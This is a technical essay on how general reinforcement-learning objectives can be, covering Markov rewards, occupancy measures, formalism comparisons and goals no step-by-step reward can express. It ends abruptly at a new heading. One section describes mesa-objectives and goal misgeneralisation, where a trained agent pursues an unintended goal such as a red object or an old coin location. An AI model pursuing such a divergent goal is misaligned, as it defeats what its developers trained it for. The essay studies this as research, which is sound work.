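# How general an objective can be in reinforcement learning, and what it still lets us predict

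## What an objective is in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. The agent might be a chess program, a robot learning to walk, or a language model that works through software tasks. At each step, the agent observes its situation and picks an action, which leads to a new situation and a numerical reward. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A walking robot might get a reward proportional to how far forward it has just moved. Learning means changing how the agent acts to increase its total reward.

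Adding up rewards is one of many ways to say which behaviors are better than others, so it helps to first describe the agent's world without rewards.

### Environments, policies and returns

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a probability for each possible starting state. Textbooks usually combine these with a reward and a discount factor and call the result a Markov decision process. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) separates the environment from the reward and discount factor to compare many objectives within the same environment. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In principle this does not limit which environments can be described, since, as Murphy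 (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, one can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past matters. The sets of states and actions are finite here, and the agent sees which state it is in.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, so with two actions and n states there are 2ⁿ deterministic policies, and infinitely many that randomise. Policies of this kind are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there.

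A policy running in an environment produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. The probability of any initial segment of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for each step, by the probability that the policy picks that action and the probability that the environment then moves to that next state. For tasks with episodes that end, researchers usually add a final state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward, so that the same notation covers tasks that end and tasks that don't.

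Now the rewards can come in. A Markov reward R(s, a, s′) attaches one number to each single transition, that is, to a state, the action the agent takes there and the state that follows. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Murphy gives γ two jobs. It keeps the sum finite when the trajectory never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it favours rewards that come sooner: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, at every step, that the whole interaction stops there.

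The return can vary from run to run because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. The expected return J(π) is the average return over the trajectories that the policy π produces. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works mostly with the value function, which is the expected return from a given state. J is the average of the value function over the starting states. Under a Markov reward, one policy is better than another exactly when its J is higher.

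### A two-choice example

A very small environment is enough to show most of what matters about objectives. An episode passes through state A, then through state B, then ends. In each state the agent chooses L or R, and the choice has no effect on where it goes next. There are four deterministic policies, LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the choice at A and the second the choice at B. The expected return of each is

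J = r(A, choice at A) + γ r(B, choice at B).

In this example, γ = 0.9. The reward is 1 for choosing L at A, 2 for choosing R at B, and 0 for the other two choices. The return is then 1 for LL, 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 for LR, 0 for RL and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for RR. The ranking from best to worst is LR, RR, LL, RL.

This ranking depends partly on the discount factor γ. If γ is lowered to 0.4, RR earns only 0.8 and falls below LL, which still earns 1, even though nothing about states A and B has changed. This is why γ is part of the objective rather than the environment.

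### Why expected return is linear

There is another way to compute J, and a good deal of the theory rests on it. Instead of following trajectories through time, count how often a policy makes each transition, and give an occurrence at step t the weight γᵗ. The expected value of this count is the occupancy measure,

m_π(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′),

a list with one entry for every transition. Conventions differ a little. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts pairs of state and action, which loses nothing because the environment fixes the chances of what comes next, and multiplies everything by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to 1 and form a probability distribution.

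The link with J takes three short steps. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so J(π) is the sum over t of γᵗ times the expected reward at step t. That expected reward is itself a sum over all transitions: the probability that the transition happens at step t, times what it pays. Now swap the order of the two sums. For each transition, the reward R(s, a, s′) comes out in front, and what remains behind it is exactly the occupancy m_π(s, a, s′). Hence

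J(π) = Σ R(s, a, s′) m_π(s, a, s′),

with the sum running over all transitions. This is an inner product: multiply two lists entry by entry and add up. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as ⟨R, F^π⟩, with F^π for the discounted visit counts.

In the two-choice example, the occupancy needs only four entries, one for each pair of state and choice. A choice at A counts 1, and a choice at B counts 0.9 because it comes one step later.

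| | (A, L) | (A, R) | (B, L) | (B, R) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
| Occupancy of LL | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Occupancy of LR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Occupancy of RL | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Occupancy of RR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Randomised policies fit the same scheme. An agent that picks each action at A with probability 0.5, and picks R at B with probability 0.75, has occupancy (0.5, 0.5, 0.225, 0.675). Its expected return is 0.5 × 1 + 0.675 × 2 = 1.85.

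Expected return under a Markov reward is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. If one policy's occupancy lies halfway between those of two others, its expected return lies halfway between theirs, whatever the reward. In the example, switching from R to L at A raises the return by exactly 1 whether the agent goes on to choose L or R at B. Rewards also add up in the toy case in Skalse and colleagues, where a robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. It earns 4 for cleaning the attic and kitchen, with no bonus or penalty for the combination.

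J is linear in the policy's own probabilities in the example because no choice affects where the agent goes, but it is not linear in them in general. Suppose instead that R at A ended the episode at once. An agent that chooses L with probability p at A and probability q at B would then have an occupancy of γpq at (B, L), and pq is not linear in p and q jointly. J is still linear in the occupancies. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the occupancies policies can achieve in a finite environment form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. A linear function on such a solid reaches its maximum at some corner, and the corners come from deterministic policies, so an agent with a Markov reward never needs to randomise to do as well as possible.

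### From rewards to objectives in general

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if intelligence means achieving goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy held, and if every goal is a reward to maximise, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the assumptions that the field usually makes without argument. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal, and Bowling and colleagues work out conditions on an agent's preferences under which it holds.

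Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of an objective that does not already include rewards. Subramani and colleagues define an objective as any ranking of the policies in an environment. The ranking must cover every pair of policies, with ties allowed, and it must be transitive, so that if π₁ is at least as good as π₂ and π₂ is at least as good as π₃, then π₁ is at least as good as π₃. They rank all the policies instead of only picking out the best one because training often stops short of the best policy, and an objective that ranks the mediocre policies correctly can guide the learner toward better ones.

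On this view, the numbers in a reward function matter only through the ranking of policies they produce. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats the reward as the form of a goal and the preference over policies as its meaning, a distinction borrowed from linguistics. In the two-choice example, adding 5 to both rewards at A raises every policy's J by 5, and doubling all four rewards doubles every J, so neither change affects the ranking. But cutting the reward for R at B from 2 to 1 lowers the J of RR to 0.9, below that of LL. This changes the objective, even though LR remains the best policy.

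The most convenient way to rank policies is to give each one a number. A policy-level objective is any function J from policies to real numbers. For example, J could give LL, LR, RL and RR the values 4, 1, 3 and 2, and give the infinitely many randomised policies any values at all. Expected return under a Markov reward is a special case in which four rewards and a discount factor determine the value of every policy. Several classes of objective fall between these two, depending on whether the function is defined in terms of transitions, whole trajectories or occupancies.

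### Three things people call the agent's objective

The objective defined so far is a mathematical object that isn't tied to a particular agent. People may mean any of three things by "the agent's objective", and their arguments go wrong when they switch from one meaning to another.

An agent's objective may mean the training score, the quantity that the learning algorithm tries to increase. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this the base objective in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In reinforcement learning, it is generally the expected return. Training uses the score to select among possible agents, but after training the agent's actions depend only on what is inside the agent.

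"Objective" may instead mean the goal that the trained agent pursues, if it pursues one. Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-objective only when the trained system itself searches through possible outputs or plans and picks among them by a criterion represented within it. That criterion can differ from the training score without anyone noticing. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score throughout training, and lead to different behavior only when the agent meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door.

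The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar case in practice, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains competent in new situations but uses that competence to pursue the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general result that if the training situations leave open which of two substantially different goals is the right one, training may produce an agent that optimises the unintended goal in other situations. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a forecasting problem. Its experiments train agents to seek one object, or first one object and then another, and test how well the training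 history predicts what the agents will pursue in unfamiliar surroundings.

Finally, people may use "objective" to mean only a function that fits a system's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective and define it as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, would recover. Such a function need not correspond to anything inside the system. They point out that a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Many different functions usually fit the same behaviour. An agent that always plays LR maximises the reward in the table above. It also maximises a reward of 50 for L at A and 0.01 for R at B, as well as the function that gives LR the value 1 and every other policy 0. We cannot tell from watching it play which of these, if any, it is pursuing.

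The training score, the pursued goal and the fitted function are all objectives in the formal sense because each ranks policies, but they can be different functions and even belong to different classes. Training with a Markov reward fixes the form of the score, but not necessarily the form of the goal that the agent ends up with.

This makes the generality of objectives more than a technical matter. Must a rational agent's objective have the additive structure that step-by-step rewards give it, or some weaker structure, or could it be any function of the policy? If an observer knows only that an agent optimises some objective from a very wide class, what can the observer predict about the agent's actions?

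## Kinds of objective, from step-by-step rewards to any function of the policy

Objectives range from a reward on single transitions to an arbitrary function of the policy. Subramani and colleagues (ICLR 2024) compared 17 ways of writing down an objective, which they call formalisms, covering much of this range. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself, they proved whether the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can.

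### What it takes to express an objective

In any one environment, a formalism can produce some set of policy orderings. For Markov rewards, this set consists of the orderings given by some choice of reward function R and discount factor γ. Formalism A can express formalism B if, in every environment, A can produce every ordering that B can. One environment where B can produce an ordering that A can't is therefore enough to show that A can't express B. The specification in A that matches an ordering may differ between environments and depend on their transition probabilities.

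Comparing only the best policies would be simpler, but it would hide differences between formalisms, as the two-choice example shows. Six strict orderings of the four deterministic policies put LR first, and a Markov reward can produce only two of them. If LR is the only best policy, L must give more reward than R at A, and R more than L at B, so RL, which gets both choices wrong, has to come last. Policies could also be sorted into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Subramani and colleagues point out that this discards the order within each group, so any difference between formalisms that appears in the sorting also appears in the full orderings.

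### From single transitions to whole trajectories

A trajectory-level objective gives each complete trajectory ξ a number f(ξ) and ranks policies by the average, J(π) = E[f(ξ)]. The discounted return is one such function, so every Markov reward defines a trajectory-level objective.

Many tasks are easiest to state by letting the reward for a step depend on what came before it. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, give the example of an agent that has to collect wood before filling a machine with it. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), the reward is a function of the whole trajectory. For example, it can be 1 if the trajectory satisfies a formal specification and 0 if it doesn't, or the number of times the trajectory has satisfied the specification.

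A trajectory-level objective can order policies in a way that no Markov reward can. Suppose an agent starts in a room and at each step either stays or leaves, and once outside it can never return. A stationary policy is then determined by one number α, the probability of leaving at each step. Let f be 1 for the trajectory in which the agent stays forever and 0 for all others. The policy with α = 0 scores 1. All other policies tie at 0, because with any α above 0, however small, the agent eventually leaves with probability 1.

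A Markov reward of 1 for each step that begins in the room, with γ = 0.9, gives an expected return of 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − α)). This is 10 at α = 0, 9.91 at α = 0.001 and 9.17 at α = 0.01. The return falls smoothly as α increases, but the objective requires a sudden drop as soon as α is above 0, and no Markov reward can produce one. Discounting gives the far future almost no weight, and a tiny α rarely affects what happens over any limited stretch of time, so a small change in α can only change the expected return slightly. If all the policies with α above 0 have the same expected return, the policy with α = 0 must have it too.

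Subramani and colleagues prove that two extensions of Markov rewards can produce exactly the same orderings as trajectory-level objectives, if the functions they apply to returns can be arbitrary. The first keeps the Markov reward but puts the return G through a function h before averaging, so that J(π) = E[h(G)]. If h is the square root, for instance, and returns are never negative, the agent prefers a certain return of 4 to an even chance of 0 or 8. The second uses several reward functions, computes a return for each, and combines the returns with some function before averaging.

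The proof encodes the trajectory in the return. Suppose an environment has ten possible transitions, numbered 0 to 9, each transition's reward is its number, and γ = 0.01. A trajectory that begins with transitions 3, 7 and 1 then has a return of 3 + 0.07 + 0.0001 + …, or 3.0701…, and the trajectory can be read from the digits. Given any f, let h decode the trajectory from the return and output f's value for that trajectory.

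With n transitions numbered 0 to n − 1, this works whenever γ is below 1/n. At the first step where two trajectories differ, their rewards differ by at least 1. The later differences, discounted back to that step, total at most γ(n − 1)/(1 − γ), which is less than 1. Later rewards therefore cannot cancel the first difference, so no two trajectories have the same return.

The proof is correct, but its construction is useless in practice. The discount factor no longer reflects how much the agent values the future, and h may take very different values at neighbouring numbers. A standard double-precision number holds about 16 digits, enough for about eight transitions in the example above. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that in many practical situations it would be reasonable to treat the trajectory-level class as strictly larger.

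### From trajectories to probabilities

In the two-choice example, the agent passes through A once and then through B. Suppose the objective is to choose L at A with probability at least one half. All policies that do this are equally good, and the others are equally bad.

No trajectory-level objective can produce this ordering. Write p for the probability of L at A and hold the agent's rule at B fixed. Each trajectory contains just one choice at A. If trajectories that begin with L have an average value of F_L, and those that begin with R have an average value of F_R, then

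J = p F_L + (1 − p) F_R.

This is linear in p. The policies with p = ½ and p = 1 tie only if F_L = F_R, but then the policy with p = 0 ties with them too. A function that gives 1 to trajectories with L and 0 to the rest favours L, but it gives each policy a score of p, so it ranks p = 0.9 above p = 0.6 when the two should tie.

An occupancy-level objective, which can be any real-valued function of the occupancy measure, handles this. The occupancy of (A, L) is p, so the function that returns 1 when this occupancy is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise, gives the right ordering.

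No single run can meet or fail the threshold, since each run contains only an L or an R and the objective concerns what would happen on average over many runs. Researchers use functions of the occupancy to make an agent explore widely, for example, or imitate another policy. In *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) ask what changes if one applies the function to the visits in a limited number of actual runs.

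In one example from Santos and colleagues, an agent chooses once between two states and then stays in the one it chose. It aims to minimise the sum of the squared occupancies, which favours spreading visits evenly. With γ = 0.9 and occupancies scaled to add up to 1, an agent that tosses a fair coin has expected occupancies of 0.1 for the starting state and 0.45 for each of the other two, and their squares sum to 0.415. But any single run ends in just one of the two states, so the occupancies are 0.1, 0.9 and 0, and their squares sum to 0.82. Judged by single runs, the coin is no better than always picking the same state. Pooling the visits from ten runs before squaring gives the coin an average score of about 0.46. They prove that for linear functions, which are the Markov rewards, the average score equals the score of the expected occupancies, however few runs there are.

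The threshold example depends on A coming up only once. If the agent instead returns to A forever, the share of L among its choices there converges to p with probability 1, by the law of large numbers. A function of the trajectory can then return 1 if the long-run share is at least ½ and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1 when p is at least ½ and 0 when p is lower. The trajectory-level class can therefore produce the ordering, because one infinite trajectory contains enough choices to infer the policy. An infinite trajectory is not enough if the choice occurs only once, as in the example of Santos and colleagues, where the run never ends but the gap remains.

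So occupancy-level objectives can express some orderings that trajectory-level objectives cannot. For stationary policies, they can also express every ordering that trajectory-level objectives can, even though a trajectory-level objective may depend on the order of events and the occupancy measure, which adds up visits, does not record that order. In the earlier example of a randomised policy, the occupancies were 0.225 for (B, L) and 0.675 for (B, R). Dividing 0.675 by their sum, 0.9, gives 0.75, the probability that the policy picks R at B. The same division recovers the policy at every state the agent ever visits. The policy at those states and the environment together determine the probability of every trajectory, and therefore the average of any f.

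Subramani and colleagues build on this with an equivalence theorem covering three formalisms: arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure, arbitrary functions of the probability distribution over trajectories, and arbitrary functions of several expected returns, each computed from its own Markov reward. Several expected returns are enough because each transition can have its own reward function, which is 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. The expected return of that function is the occupancy of the transition, so the full set of expected returns is the occupancy measure. The two-choice example needs only four such rewards if we count pairs of state and choice. An environment with 100 states and 10 actions needs 100 × 10 × 100, or 100,000.

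### States the agent never reaches

Suppose the two-choice example also has a state C, with the same choices L and R, that can never be reached. Two policies that both choose L at A and R at B, and differ only at C, produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. They therefore have the same occupancy measure, so every occupancy-level objective must rank them equal. A policy-level objective can rank them differently because it is a function of the policy itself. For example, J could be 1 for policies that pick L at C and 0 for all others.

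In Subramani and colleagues' version, the extra state is reachable, but neither policy ever goes there. Preferences like this can be reasonable. An engineer might want a robot to have the right response to a fire even if the model of its environment contains no fires. If the model gave fires even a tiny probability, the response would show up in the occupancy measure, and an occupancy-level objective could take it into account.

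### Rankings that no number can capture

It might seem that nothing lies beyond policy-level objectives, but some rankings don't fit on the number line.

Let p be the probability of L at A and q the probability of R at B. Suppose we rank policies by p and use q only to break ties. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Suppose some function J reproduced this ordering. For any fixed p, raising q from 0 to 1 must raise J, so the values of J for that p span an interval of positive length. The intervals for different values of p can't overlap, because a policy with a higher p ranks above one with a lower p whatever their q. Every interval contains a fraction, so each p between 0 and 1 would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because all the fractions can be put in a numbered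 list, but all the numbers between 0 and 1 can't. So no such J exists.

The problem arises only from the continuum of randomised policies. Assigning 3 to LR, 2 to LL, 1 to RR and 0 to RL reproduces the ordering of the four deterministic policies.

People sometimes want strict priorities, where no gain on a lesser aim makes up for any loss on a greater one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops the theory of such objectives for sequential decisions and gives a condition under which preferences require an ordered list of utilities instead of a single reward. Under that theory, there is still a single stationary policy that is optimal from every state.

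The lexicographic ordering depends only on occupancies, since p and q can easily be computed from them. Subramani and colleagues therefore distinguish functions of the occupancy measure from orderings of occupancy measures, and show that such orderings are as expressive as orderings of trajectory distributions or of lists of expected returns. Orderings of occupancies include the lexicographic one, which no real-valued function can represent, but they can't express a preference about the unreachable state C, which a real-valued function of the policy can. Only one of the 17 formalisms covers both kinds of objective, and it consists of writing down the ranking of policies.

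### Five formalisms that overlap

Most of the classes so far are too broad to train an agent on directly. The formalisms researchers use in practice are narrower, and they can't all be ranked from least to most general.

A reward machine is a small automaton that follows the agent's progress and changes the reward function as it goes. Krug and Neider describe a robot that must visit one office, then another, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The machine keeps track of which visit comes next. Adding the machine's state to the environment's state makes the reward depend only on the latest transition again. But the agent can then also base its actions on the machine's state, so its policies are no longer stationary in the original environment.

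Linear temporal logic expresses a task as a formula about the whole trajectory, using words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A policy's score is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula. Limit-average reward scores a policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting. Regularised reinforcement learning keeps the discounted reward and adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities in each state it visits, for example to encourage or discourage randomness. An outer nonlinear Markov reward is any function of a single expected return, such as the threshold objective.

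Each of the five fails to produce some ordering that others can.

| Formalism | An ordering it cannot produce | Formalisms that can |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Staying for ever beats any chance of leaving, and all chances of leaving tie | Temporal logic, limit-average |
| Temporal logic | Three policies in strict order, with no chance involved | All four others |
| Limit-average | Any preference between policies that differ only in their early steps | All four others |
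| Regularised | Two choices should differ from each other | Reward machine, temporal logic, outer nonlinear |
| Outer nonlinear | Using all three available actions beats leaving one out | Reward machine, temporal logic |

Temporal logic can't rank three policies without a tie when nothing is random. A formula is either true or false, so every policy scores 0 or 1. Limit-average reward does worst in the two-choice example, where it ranks all policies equal because two steps don't affect an average over infinitely many. Reward machines can't express the cliff at α = 0 because, like Markov rewards, they discount.

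An outer nonlinear objective, which applies a function to the expected return, cannot express the requirement that an agent eventually take each of three actions, but a temporal-logic formula can. Suppose the agent chooses forever among actions with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Always taking the middle action earns an average of 1 per step, and so does taking all three equally often, so any function of the expected return must give these two policies the same score. Changing the rewards doesn't help, because either two of them are equal or one lies between the other two. In both cases, some policy that takes all three actions has the same expected return as one that doesn't.

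Reward machines, temporal logic and limit-average reward are all trajectory-level objectives, so they share the straight-line limitation. None of them can produce the threshold ordering. They also can't rank always choosing L at A equal to always choosing R there, with both above a coin toss. A regularised objective that penalises randomness does rank them this way. But regularised objectives can't do everything limit-average reward can. Subramani and colleagues construct an environment in which some policies make a certain choice at most once, before reaching a state where they stay, while others keep coming back to it. Limit-average reward can treat the choice as irrelevant for the first group and important for the second. A regularised objective attaches the same worth to the choice in both cases. They find similar counterexamples in both directions for every pair among the five.

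In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), a translation from logical tasks to limit-average rewards only has to get the best policies right, meaning that any policy that maximises the reward must also maximise the probability of completing the task. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) reports that such a translation exists for temporal logic and for a broader class of tasks. Earlier work had proved that there is no robust translation from general temporal logic to discounted rewards. The 2025 result is consistent with the table because the translation may change the order of all the policies below the best, and its rewards have to carry some memory of the past. Memory is needed because a limit-average reward on single transitions would tie even the best policy with the worst in the two-choice example. The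 requirement is stricter than that of Subramani and colleagues in one respect, since the translation is not allowed to depend on the transition probabilities.

### What the comparison leaves out

The results concern stationary policies. Subramani and colleagues note that without this restriction, occupancy orderings fall from near the top of their diagram to a place where they can no longer express every objective that reward machines can. Suppose one agent tosses a coin at A and repeats the same choice at B, while another tosses a fresh coin each time. Both have an occupancy of 0.5 for each choice at A and 0.45 for each choice at B, so no objective based on occupancies can distinguish them. But with a reward machine that remembers the choice at A and gives a reward of 1 for repeating it, the first agent has an expected return of 0.9 and the second 0.45. All the results showing that one formalism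 cannot express another still hold for policies with memory, as do many of the positive results.

Several equivalences also rest on functions that nobody would use, and sensible restrictions on those functions would change which kinds of objective can express which others. For example, if the outer function applied to an expected return J had to be strictly increasing, it would have no effect, because it would rank policies exactly as J does. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with limits on numerical precision, on the number of reward functions, or on how irregular the functions may be. They leave aside how hard each kind of objective is to optimise, though they suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general.

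### The form of a goal and its meaning

Abel and Ho distinguish a reward from the preferences it stands for, which helps separate what a formalism can express from how easy it is to use. Two formalisms can express the same things and still differ in how easy they are to work with. Trajectory-level objectives and inner functions of the return are an extreme case, because they can produce the same orderings, but only through the digit code.

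Some changes to a reward alter its form without changing which policies it favors. Abel and Ho use the example of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal. But if a runner training for a marathon takes satisfaction in beating yesterday's time, the best plan is to slow down and speed up again forever, unless slowing down is penalized as much as improving is rewarded. The safe way to shape a reward is to choose a number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. Every policy's expected return then shifts by the same amount, so the entire ranking of policies stays the same, not only the best one.

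Abel and Ho tabulate about a dozen goal languages by what they can express and what they make easy, including whether they support dynamic programming, the standard way of computing good policies step by step. Their table lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward. This is only half right by the test of Subramani and colleagues, because Markov rewards can rank policies that differ only in their early steps, while limit-average rewards can't. Abel and Ho also suggest that the field may have chosen its usual rules for combining rewards largely because they make a policy's value easy to compute. Someone who started from preferences might have chosen other rules.

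## Goals that a step-by-step reward cannot state

Some of the goals that a Markov reward cannot express are quite ordinary. This matters because Subramani and colleagues built several of their environments to separate one formalism from another, and it would be a minor limitation if a Markov reward failed to produce only orderings that nobody wants. The simplest of the ordinary goals can be stated in the two-choice example.

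### Checking both doors

Suppose a security robot makes two rounds a night, and on each round it checks either the left door (L) or the right door (R). Checking each door once is better than checking the same door twice, and the order doesn't matter. So LR and RL should both rank above LL and RR.

No Markov reward can do this. Write out the expected returns and add them in pairs:

J(LR) + J(RL) = r(A, L) + γ r(B, R) + r(A, R) + γ r(B, L)

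J(LL) + J(RR) = r(A, L) + γ r(B, L) + r(A, R) + γ r(B, R)

Both lines contain the same four terms, so the sums are equal. If LR and RL each had a higher return than LL and RR, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of the four rewards and the discount factor can express the goal. The reward for a choice at B cannot depend on the choice at A, but the goal requires the two choices to differ. A trajectory-level objective can express this goal by giving 1 to trajectories in which the choices differ and 0 to the rest.

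Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, base their main impossibility result on this pattern. They imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through a reward. The designer may name a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse. The designer may also give a partial ordering of policies, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can express a task like "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the subgoal within twenty". They prove that some tasks of each kind have no Markov reward, and the two-door goal is an example for all three.

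The result also holds when the agent's choices affect where it goes. In any finite environment, if a policy is not optimal, changing its choice in some single state will improve it. Suppose LR is best and RL is slightly worse. A single change to RL gives LL or RR, so one of these must be better than RL. If LR and RL tie for best, at least one of LL and RR ties with them, because mixing optimal choices gives another optimal policy. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make "always move in the same direction" the only optimal behaviour on a grid. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, so is going left in some squares and up in others.

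### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues use the same fact about single changes to test whether a task has a reward. For a set of acceptable policies, their algorithm first lists the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in just one state, and computes how often each of these policies visits each state. It then looks for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. These requirements are linear in the rewards, so the search is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The other unacceptable policies need no check, because any series of single improvements from one of them to the best policy must include a fringe policy.

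For the two doors, the fringe consists of LL and RR. The requirements sum to J(LL) + J(RR) + 2ε ≤ J(LR) + J(RL). Since the two sums of J values are equal, ε cannot be above 0, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the task's description, which can be very long. With 20 states and two actions, a full ordering has to rank more than a million deterministic policies.

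To see how common it is for a task to have no step-by-step reward that expresses it, researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, no reward could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore also arises outside contrived examples. But a random set of policies is hardly a typical human goal, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a designer would run into the problem.

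Part of the difficulty comes from requiring all acceptable policies to have equal returns. Suppose every policy is acceptable except RR. If LL ties with RL, the choice at A doesn't affect the return, and if LL ties with LR, the choice at B doesn't affect it either, so RR must tie with them too. Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, where acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. A reward of 1 for L in either state then works, with returns of 1.9 for LL, 1 for LR, 0.9 for RL and 0 for RR. However, the weaker requirement doesn't help with the two doors.

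*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards characterises it, even when no single reward does. In the door example, let L earn 1 at A and 1/γ at B, so that the return counts how often the robot checks the left door. The return is 2 for LL, 1 for LR and RL, and 0 for RR. Let the second reward be the first with its sign reversed. Only LR and RL have a return of at least 1 under the first reward and at least −1 under the second.

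### Several aims and one reward

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) examine kinds of goal that engineers already use. They ask when a single Markov reward can rank all policies, including randomised ones, in the same order as such a goal does.

Suppose an agent has several rewards, perhaps one for speed and one for safety, with expected returns J₁ to Jₖ and some rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can match the rule only if the rule amounts to maximising a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ. This is because the return of the single reward is linear in the occupancy measure, as are J₁ to Jₖ, and a linear function that depends only on J₁ to Jₖ must be a weighted sum of them.

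This excludes most of the rules people might want, such as maximising the lowest of several expected returns. In the two-choice example, let J₁ be 1 for policies that choose L at A and J₂ be 1 for policies that choose R at B, with both 0 otherwise, after scaling away the discount. The lower of the two is 1 for LR and 0 for the other three policies. A Markov reward would have to make LL, RL and RR tie, but then LR would have to tie with them too, because of the equal sums. The rule has a matching reward only if the same return is the lowest for every policy, in which case the other returns have no effect.

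Maximising one return while keeping another above a minimum is just as hard to express. A reward can express this goal only if every policy meets the minimum, no policy exceeds it, or the two rewards rank policies the same way.

Strict priority is a lexicographic ordering, which no real-valued function can represent once policies may randomise. Putting a very large weight on the more important reward only approximates this ordering. For example, under 10J₁ + J₂, a policy with J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 1 scores higher than one with J₁ = 0.55 and J₂ = 0, although strict priority for J₁ would favour the second policy.

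### Risk

An agent is cautious if it maximizes the average of a concave function of the return, such as the square root. With the square root, it prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble's average return is 5.5.

Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories the same way have returns that differ only by rescaling and shifting. An increasing function such as the square root keeps the ranking but does more than rescale and shift the return, so no Markov reward has the transformed return.

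A cautious agent's best choice can depend on what it has already won, which a Markov reward leaves out. Suppose an agent maximizes the expected square root of its total winnings, and can take either a sure 5 or a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 11. It refuses the gamble if it has won nothing so far but accepts if it has already won 100, because √105 is 10.25 while the average of √100 and √111 is 10.27.

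Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but some condition is. With γ = 0.01, per-step rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank trajectories by the first step at which they differ. Rewards of 0, 1 and 5 produce the same ranking, but neither return is a rescaled copy of the other. Requiring a condition is no real limitation, since γ is usually 0.9 or more in practice.

The theorem also covers trajectories that cannot happen in a given environment, so some environments are exceptions. If only one path leads to each state, the last state determines the whole history, and a reward at the end can be any function of the total. Skalse and Abate consider this exception unhelpful because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would stop working in a different one.

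### Keeping a way back

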